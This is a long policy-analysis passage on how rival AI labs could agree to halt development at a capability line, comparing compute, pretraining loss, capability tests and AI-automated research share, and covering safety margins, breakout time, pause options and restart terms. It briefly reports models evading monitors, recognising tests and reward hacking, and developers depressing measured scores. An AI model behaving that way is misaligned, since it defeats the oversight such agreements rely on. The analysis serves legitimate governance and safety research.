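The change may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and could use the additional computing power it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this view, part of the fall comes from delayed progress arriving at once, and the rate may slow again. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have presented it as the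 default explanation.

The earlier figures fit this account. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Newer models train more heavily on code, and the test text is code.

If models' abilities had improved as suddenly as loss fell, broader measures should show it too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score, shows no break at that time, and neither does a similar index from METR. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers: models can also get better at using a long answer to work through a problem, which can raise test scores while loss barely moves. The balance between this kind of progress and lower loss may have changed over time in OpenAI's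 models.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, lists them.

First, loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's models show a larger difference:

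| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the number by arranging training or formatting the test differently. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. Developers could also find better ways to train while the limit was in place, then make rapid progress once it rose.

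Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much improvement a limit on loss would leave uncontrolled. The study covers 19 public-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so about 52% of the improvement (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) would have continued even if loss had stayed fixed.

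If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, and no data exist for that situation. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile if the goal is to slow development, but a halt would also need to cover the rest of training.

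Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki had already asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

### Comparing two companies' losses

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less pronounced than OpenAI's. Each company measured its models on its own code, so we can compare how fast their losses fell but not the loss values themselves. Alder and Birch would face the same problem with any shared limit.

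Part of the problem is easy to fix. Suppose both companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to 120 for each. Birch's model splits the passage into 130 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.92, while Alder's splits it into 160, which gives 0.75. Alder's model looks much closer to the limit only because it splits the passage into more tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both companies the same figure. Several OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment wasn't hard, and Ivanov's study made one. Davidmanheim replies that the people proposing a common rule shouldn't leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

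Choosing the text is harder. Birch would reveal trade secrets if it gave Alder its private code for a test. If they use public text, one of the models may have seen it in training. A neutral tester could avoid both problems by collecting text that appeared after the companies finished gathering their training data. Ivanov did this with web pages, code and other material, and the kind of text made little difference to the main result. This eases Ord's concern somewhat, although it doesn't check OpenAI's own curve.

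A company near a limit on loss would also have a reason to make its model look like a worse predictor than it is, whereas developers normally want their models to do well on tests. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some words that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would catch that, but a company might find less obvious ways to raise its model's measured loss.

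In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought a developer could easily raise perplexity without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to manipulate. Sabotage would be harder if a tester chose the text after training, because the company couldn't target particular passages.

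### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests can measure the danger much more directly. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulated version of the experiment with novices that Karnofsky had in mind. Its results would be much better evidence of a model's ability to give weapons advice than the model's loss.

Tests become less useful for measuring progress as models approach the highest score they can reach. Understanding AI traces this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. An agreement between rivals to stop at 95% would therefore never have taken effect.

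Indices such as the ECI last longer because researchers can add harder tests. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the ECI uses item response theory, which can also compare students who took different exams. This method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together from the pattern of results. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few of the results link its private tests to the public ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. If two rivals used different versions, both could promise to stop at 160 and mean quite different levels of ability.

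An overall index can also fail to show whether the ability that matters has changed. A model might gain ten points by getting better at mathematics, law and translation without becoming better at evading its monitors. For a stopping point, rivals would probably want separate tests of the few abilities that worry them most, though an index could help them decide when to run them.

A developer that wants a low score can, for example, give the model too little time or poor tools, or train it to fail on certain kinds of question. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. In a 2025 call for research, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their role in if-then commitments. Both evaluation methods and models have improved since then, but METR's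 researchers still find the abilities most relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure.

### How much of the research AI is doing

Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. A company could watch for this directly by tracking how much of its research is done by AI. This measure would be little help in assessing the risk of biological weapons, but it is more closely related to losing control over AI development than training compute or training loss is.

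In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company published its own figures for all three and expected them to change if developers coordinated on pacing. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like these, so a rival wouldn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word.

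OpenAI instead compares how long its AI agents run with how long its people work. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. In May, agents had still been running for less time in total than people were working. This ratio doesn't show how much work the agents do, because an agent may spend eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or the reverse. In the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI says some of these figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

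Even an exact measure of AI's share of the work wouldn't show how much faster research was going. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 for writing code and 40 for waiting while experiments run. If AI writes all the code ten times faster, the project still takes 46 days, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast. If the waiting time grows because more researchers are competing for the same computers, the gain could be smaller still.

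METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how hard it is to measure the acceleration itself. METR had unusually close access, but redactions prevented outsiders from checking much of its reasoning. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

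Outsiders could see from a chart that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had started to rise faster, and many people took this as a sign that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may instead have started to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't.

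dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways, for example with only the public models or with no trend lines. METR had argued that a single jump couldn't explain the pattern. dprkay found that the points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a rate of improvement 1.63 times the earlier one. That would leave room for some help from AI, but less than a simple reading of the chart suggests.

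Suppose Alder and Birch had agreed to stop when AI doubled the speed of their research. Birch's scores start to rise twice as fast, as Anthropic's did. Alder says Birch has reached the line, and Birch says it has only adopted a better training method. Both could be sincere, and neither could prove the other wrong from the scores.

Birch could also lower its reported share without changing much, by asking employees to approve each decision an agent makes and then describing the work as led by people. A common definition would help, and OpenAI has already sorted its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into six phases, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. But an outside evaluator would still need to watch people at work to find out whether they were directing the agents or just approving their decisions.

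### Combining the indicators

Rivals who use more than one indicator must decide how many have to reach their limits before the halt begins. Suppose each of two indicators misses one dangerous system in five and gives a false alarm for one safe system in ten, and their errors are unrelated. If either one can start the halt, the rivals will miss 4% of dangerous systems but wrongly stop 19% of safe ones. If both must reach their limits, false alarms fall to 1%, but the rivals will miss 36% of dangerous systems.

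Alder, which fears the next system more, will want either indicator to be enough to show that the line has been reached, while Birch will want to require both. Alder's version is harder to manipulate, because Birch would have to keep both figures down instead of just one. But both indicators will often be wrong for the same reason. For example, if Birch moves its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a narrow count of compute and a measurement of loss will both miss the change.

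It therefore makes more sense to use each indicator for a different purpose than to count how many of them show that the line has been reached. Compute can identify the models that need close attention, as long as the count includes every stage of training. Loss can give an early warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning has added most of a model's practical skills. Tests of specific dangerous abilities should then determine whether the company has reached the stopping point, and testers should repeat them as reinforcement learning continues. The share of research that AI does can determine how often testers measure everything else, since a company that automates its research may approach the stopping point much faster.

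Rivals should also measure models before release. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. An agreement that covered only public models would have missed it.

### Who should be able to change the measures

All of these indicators will need to change over time. Compute limits weaken as algorithms improve, models reach top scores on the tests, and a new training method can change how loss relates to ability. If each company can veto any change, whichever one benefits from an outdated measure will keep it. But if a company can change the rules alone, it will be tempted to relax them as its own model approaches the limit, or to tighten them against the leader if it is behind.

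The companies can settle some changes in advance. For example, they could agree that a compute limit of 10²⁶ operations will fall to 4 × 10²⁵ after a year, to match the estimated improvement in algorithms, unless both accept a different figure. For changes they can't foresee, they could appoint an independent technical body with limited powers. It might be allowed to replace a test that no longer works only if the new test puts existing models on the same side of the line as the old one did. That condition would prevent obvious abuse, but it would give little guidance on how a new test should treat a model more capable than any existing one.

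The same body could also see both companies' confidential results and announce only whether either had reached the line. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss gave its rivals a clearer picture of its position. A yes or no would reveal much less, and neither company would learn exactly how far ahead the other was. Anthropic already plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, so the body might not have to arrange such access from scratch.

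It should be easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss would fall by 0.078 during a six-month negotiation, so a slow procedure could approve a stricter limit after the companies had passed it. The technical body could be allowed to tighten a limit for a few months while the companies consider its evidence, and the change would lapse unless they renewed it. Loosening a limit should require the consent of both companies, and should not be allowed while either has a model close to the line.

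## Where to draw the line, what stops, and how work restarts

Suppose Alder and Birch have chosen their indicators and appointed a technical body to interpret them. They must still specify in the clause how far short of the danger level they will stop, which work will stop, and what would allow it to restart.

### The safety margin

Development doesn't end at the moment a model reaches the line. Someone has to notice, a judge has to rule that the model has reached it, and engineers have to shut the work down. Progress continues in the meantime. The safety margin is the distance between the agreed stopping point and the estimated danger level, and it has to cover that progress as well as any error in the measurement:

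margin = speed of progress × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt) + measurement error

The margin is easiest to measure in months of progress at today's speed. Suppose testers examine each company's best model every three months, so they may take three months to notice that a model has crossed the line. A ruling takes another two months, and the shutdown takes one. The tests could also misjudge a model by up to three months of progress. If progress continues at today's speed, the margin must be 6 + 3 = 9 months. If the companies think the danger level is 12 months of progress away, they should draw the line 3 months of progress ahead of their current models.

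If the speed of progress doubles, the same six-month response covers 12 months of progress, so the margin must be 2 × 6 + 3 = 15 months. That puts the line three months behind the current models, so the companies should already have stopped. To keep the margin at nine months, they would have to cut their response time from six months to three.

A doubling is not an extreme assumption, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Alder and Birch should therefore use the fastest speed they expect between the line and the danger level, even if progress is slower when they sign.

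Progress also comes in jumps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in AI's abilities with the time people need to assess and respond to them. It notes that frequent changes don't necessarily reduce people's ability to control AI, because the size of each change and the existing safety margin also matter. If each new model is four months of progress ahead of the last, a company just below the line could end up almost four months past it with its next model. The companies could add four months to the margin, or test partly trained models to anticipate the jump.

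The formula takes the estimate of the danger level as given, and Alder and Birch disagree about that estimate. But they can observe most of what goes into the margin by timing their tests and rehearsing a shutdown. Birch has a reason to pay for faster testing, because each month cut from the response time lets the companies draw the line a month of progress higher. Alder should be willing to accept that trade if the faster tests are as reliable as the old ones.

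### Breakout time

The example so far assumes that both companies stop when the judge tells them to. If Birch carries on in secret, the time it needs to get from the permitted level to the danger level matters most. Arms control specialists call this breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

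Unlike a stock of enriched uranium, which doesn't help anyone enrich more, a capable AI model can help build its successor. A higher line therefore shortens breakout time both because a violator has less development left to do and because it starts with better tools.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's illustrative numbers, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. If the end of this period is the danger level and rivals stop halfway through the progress, a violator with the leader's resources could reach that level in three months. If they stop a quarter of the way through, Gan's equations imply that the violator would need about seven months. A six-month response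 would therefore be fast enough if rivals stopped at the quarter mark, but much too slow if they stopped at the halfway mark.

Limiting computer chips would also help, but in Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. A violator with a quarter of the leader's chips would need about five and a half months from the halfway line, instead of three.

A line can also become less safe while everyone obeys it. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, doubling every six months. If a country that is six months behind broke the agreement on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waited a year, it would take 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months. A system that takes ten months to detect a violation would therefore detect it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. Gan concludes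 that a long agreement needs a response standard that changes over time, an earlier restart, or extra safeguards.

The most drastic way to lengthen breakout time is to get rid of the chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on extinction risk from AI, considered this for the international agreement they drafted in November 2025. If countries decommissioned both the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft agreement keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on monitoring and enforcement instead.

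### What has to stop

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrow kind of halt in *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises the five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
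4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds.

The developers could do this voluntarily, sign an agreement with one another, or each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. The choice affects their antitrust risk.

The scheme disrupts little work, but it depends on what "similar" means. If Birch's model fails, Alder may argue that its own model should be exempt because it was trained differently. The pause also begins only after somebody has built a dangerous model. That may be acceptable if the danger is that the model gives advice on weapons, since its developer can block access to it. It is much less reassuring if the model might evade its developer's control.

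The word "pause" needs a definition because real interruptions can stop different things. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes two delays that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In February the company had rolled back a model's training after finding reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its developers score its work. In April it had frozen the environments it uses for reinforcement learning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without explaining what would trigger the pause or how the company would carry it out.

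In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options for regulating how companies use their computers and models. The rules would apply even if no particular model had failed. The group, which forecasts AI development, wrote the options for the US government but thinks versions of them would also suit an international agreement.

| Option | What companies must do | A weakness |
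|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use computing power only to serve customers with existing models | They may prepare training data in advance for use after the pause |
| Compute shares | Use, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before AI reaches the most dangerous levels |
| Older models only | Use only models trained at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
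| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk of existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | Companies will press the assessors for lower estimates |

Only the temporary pause is a complete stop. The group sees it as a stopgap until the government can introduce compute shares or the rule about older models, and thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best long-term system.

An inspector may be unable to tell whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of the work they count toward their required share of computing for safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would be paying for results that its competitors could also use. The group would start by requiring about 5%, which is small enough to be acceptable even if companies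 in effect spent all of it on making their models more capable, and raise the share once the details worked. Because publishing everything might discourage companies from using their best methods in safety research, they could ask auditors to let them withhold more.

The rule about older models is a much longer version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. It has little effect when progress is slow but a large effect once AI starts to speed up its own development. People who doubt that this will happen could accept the rule because they expect it to barely affect them. Under the rule, the public would also usually get a model before the company used it to build the next one.

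A risk ceiling of 1% a month is very high. The AI Futures Project points out that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But in the project's worked example, an unrestricted 18-month race would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling would reduce that to about 40%. The assessors would also have to estimate a risk that nobody has measured, under pressure from the companies they were assessing.

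The best option also depends on who is bound by it. Gan simulated the leading country adopting some of these rules while its rival kept racing. A monthly risk ceiling and a limit on using recent models both reduced the leader's own risk but raised global risk. They slowed the leader most when it was close to the most powerful systems, which let its less careful rival catch up. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. Restraining both countries would avoid this problem, so a rule that is dangerous for one country to adopt alone may still suit a joint agreement.

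Scher and colleagues would stop far more. Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Developers may train an existing model further, using up to 10²³ additional operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

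Developers had already exceeded the upper limit with some models in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but developers can't confidently predict a model's abilities before they train it.

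They would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes 27 times as much. Some advances come all at once, and by one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If research continued, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including home computers. The draft allows safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and people could keep using existing models.

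### Stopping now or at a later line

A plan to stop later works only if developers recognise the line before they cross it. Scher and colleagues doubt that they will and would rather stop now. If nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, a cautious limit keeps developers from crossing the line by accident.

They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Until then, an agreement has to control only training, but afterward it would also have to control everyone who could run the model, which would require much more intrusive inspections. If the model could do AI research, it might find more efficient algorithms that made the limits on hardware useless. Meanwhile, more chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret facilities.

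The AI Futures Project adds that a government planning to act later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached one milestone when AI has already passed the next. An early limit also gives officials practice and sets a precedent.

The first argument for a later line is that a halt has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the US lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. If the danger level is ten years away, a halt today would bring those drawbacks for years before it prevented anything.

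Extra time may also be more useful later, when safety researchers can study more capable systems and use them in their work. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of an 18-month race, so a delay then would protect people from more of it than the same delay at the start. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest safety problems, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They think automating safety research might work but would be an irresponsible gamble.

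A later line is also easier to agree on. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor China was worried enough to halt. Governments that aren't that worried could still sign a promise to halt later if certain conditions are met.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a gentler design meant to win wider agreement. Companies would delay their next major release by about two weeks, then lengthen the required gap by two weeks each time until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. Release dates are public, so anyone could check them, and the companies could speed up again if one of them cheated. But the rule covers only releases, so a company could train several more internal prototypes, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, while it waited.

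Members of the AI Futures Project are all confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now, which some think would be clearly good and others think would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want to try moderate limits immediately. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path to their agreement, starting with openness and shared monitoring.

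The safety margin brings the two positions closer together. A person who wants to stop just before AI can automate its own development has to start the halt earlier, to allow for the progress made during the response. With the numbers used for Alder and Birch, if the danger level is 12 months away and progress doubles in speed, the halt has to start immediately. A later line is reasonable only for people who also expect a fast response or a distant danger level.

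### Proving that work may resume

Negotiators have few models for lifting a limit, though they can copy the limit itself from earlier agreements. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified what the parties had to achieve before the treaty would end. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

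Finke separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. A good condition should track whether the risk has fallen, and everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it. These aims conflict. A calendar date is clear but shows nothing about safety. Progress in safety research tracks the risk much more closely, but experts can argue about it indefinitely.

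For example, the parties might agree to resume once a capable model could resist every attempt to make it produce harmful content. Finke describes a test of this kind in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If Alder and Birch had resumed because of the first test, they would have done so before their condition was met.

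A record without accidents is also weak evidence, because it would cover only the systems the agreement allowed. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose. The parties could instead ask a council of experts, but governments may not want to bind themselves to its judgment, especially if its members weigh unemployment and extinction differently than the governments do.

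Scher and colleagues suggest a combination of conditions, including a safety research field with years of success behind it, agreement among experts that its methods work, and a single monitored project to develop AI from then on. These are sensible goals, but they leave room for dispute because a party that had fallen behind could always say the evidence wasn't good enough yet.

The restart can be dangerous even if everyone agrees that the conditions have been met. Companies will probably have built more data centres during the pause, and the AI Futures Project compares this unused computing power to "dry tinder". On Gan's assumptions, research capacity doubles every year, so a company that resumed work after two years would advance four times as fast as before. With Alder and Birch's original response time of six months and measurement error of three months, the margin would have to grow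 from 9 months to 4 × 6 + 3 = 27 months. Alder and Birch should therefore raise the limit in small steps and restrict the pace as well as the level. The AI Futures Project has also proposed that, if an international agreement collapses, each side should be able to destroy the other's extra computing power.

### How long the agreement should last

A longer pause allows more safety research, with diminishing returns. In Gan's model, two countries that race have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. A joint pause of one year reduces that to 27%, two years to 7% and four years to 1.5%. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely reaches the most advanced level. If the other country then continues its own program, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%.

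Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would have to approve those conditions. If they couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, because members might need to respond to an outsider building one. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined notice periods in 86 international agreements, and about 28% of those periods were four months or shorter.

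Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration with 12 months' notice for withdrawal, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. They propose long notice mainly to protect members from the country that is leaving, whereas short notice protects them from a country outside the agreement.

In a 2001 paper, the political scientist Koremenos argued that states often limit how long their agreements last when they are unsure how the benefits will be divided. They try the agreement for a while, see who gains, and renegotiate. Because renegotiation takes time and effort, this makes sense only if the uncertainty is large enough. A later study of a sample of international agreements supported the idea that uncertainty leads states to choose limited terms.

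The main example in the 2001 paper is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Countries such as West Germany and Italy, which would give up the option of building these weapons, didn't know how much they would lose by doing so and wanted a time limit. The compromise was 25 years, followed by a conference on whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

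A time limit could help Alder and Birch in the same way, since neither would be stuck forever with a bad deal. But a company can more easily guess who will gain from a short agreement, which weakens the veil of uncertainty. Koremenos's argument also depends on what the parties can learn. During a halt they could find out how fast safety research advances and whether their rivals obey the rules, but they would learn much less about the systems they had agreed not to build.

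### What a review reopens

A review clause would let the companies correct a line they drew in the wrong place. Scher and colleagues include a review conference every three years in their proposed agreement, but acknowledge this may be too slow for AI. In urgent cases, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a compute limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council would start with the US and China as members, and either country could block the change.

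But a review also gives both sides another chance to bargain. Suppose Alder and Birch signed their pact when they were evenly matched, and a year later Birch would have a 90% chance of winning any race that ended safely. Using the earlier numbers, the pact is worth 3 to Birch and racing is worth 3.3. If the agreement ends unless both renew it, Birch can demand a payment to stay, which is the argument they had avoided by signing early.

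Alder and Birch may start competing long before the review, because whichever arrives with more chips and better plans could ask for better terms. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to expire will use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of work.

The companies could instead have the agreement continue unless both consent to a change. Birch could then no longer threaten to let it expire, but either company could refuse to correct a badly drawn line. The rule for what happens when they disagree therefore matters as much as the review date.

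The companies can reduce the problem by agreeing on some corrections when they sign, for instance by using the margin formula itself. If the technical body found that progress had doubled, the line would automatically fall by six months of progress, unless the companies had cut their response time enough to make up for it. Neither company would know in advance which of them this would stop. They would still have to negotiate anything the formula didn't cover, including a new estimate of the danger level.

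## Whether rivals would still stop when the line is reached

The pact between Alder and Birch was worth 3 to each, compared with 0.5 for a race between equals, but we assumed that both would keep it. They sign the pact when neither knows who will be ahead, but they have to stop later, when one of them may know. If Birch then has a 90% chance of winning any race that ends safely, racing is worth 3.3 to it, so it would rather break the pact.

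Evenly matched companies also have an incentive to break the pact. If Birch secretly keeps developing while Alder stops, Birch is sure to win unless there is a disaster. With the same 30% risk of disaster, Birch's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, compared with 3 under the pact. It would be only 0.5 if Alder noticed immediately and raced as well.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both companies prefer the deal to a race, but each can foresee that the other may later gain by breaking it. Quick detection would stop Birch from gaining by cheating in secret, but it wouldn't help if a lead grew so long that Birch would rather race openly. Companies that sign early, behind the veil of uncertainty, can't yet tell whether that will happen.

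### Racing against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady speed g, below the companies' top speed.

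There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on how far the more capable company is above the threshold. A company's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

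Suppose both companies start exactly on the threshold, one unit of time is a year, and α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5. If both pace, meaning they advance at the same speed as the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.1 a year without any risk. After discounting, each company's profits are worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times what it now earns in a year.

If they race, their profits grow by 0.2 a year, but they also face a hazard λ, which reduces the value of future profits in the same way as extra discounting. Racing is therefore worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2 + λ) to each. Pacing is better for both if λ is above 0.1, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. (If the hazard rises as the companies get further above the threshold, λ stands for the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh call this the effective hazard.)

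The analysis compares two strategies, racing and pacing. Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level with each other at the threshold both advance as fast as the threshold moves. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it, unless the leader would gain more by continuing to race. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither company can do better by changing only its own strategy.

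| Hazard per year | Value to each if both race | Value to each if both pace | Strategies that can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

The boundaries between these cases are at (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 and (1 − g)α = 0.25. Faster safety research lowers both, because the companies give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. If g rose to 0.8, for example, the boundaries would fall to 0.04 and 0.1.

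### Why a deal that benefits both may still fail

At a hazard of 0.15, both companies do better if both pace than if both race. But a company that raced while its rival paced forever would get 10, and the rival would get 2. If they had to choose once and could never respond to each other, each would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

Pacing can survive because each company can respond if the other speeds up. If Birch speeds up and Alder immediately does the same, Birch gets 4 instead of 10, less than the 5 it would have got by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, a threat to race forever after any violation can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to both companies as racing. Above that boundary, neither company needs the threat. At a hazard of 0.30, for example, a company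 would get only 4 by racing, even if its rival never responded.

But racing is also an equilibrium at 0.15. If Birch expects Alder to race regardless, slowing down for good would leave Birch with 2 instead of 4. The companies could know that pacing is better for both and still race because neither expects the other to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought it would be very hard to enforce.

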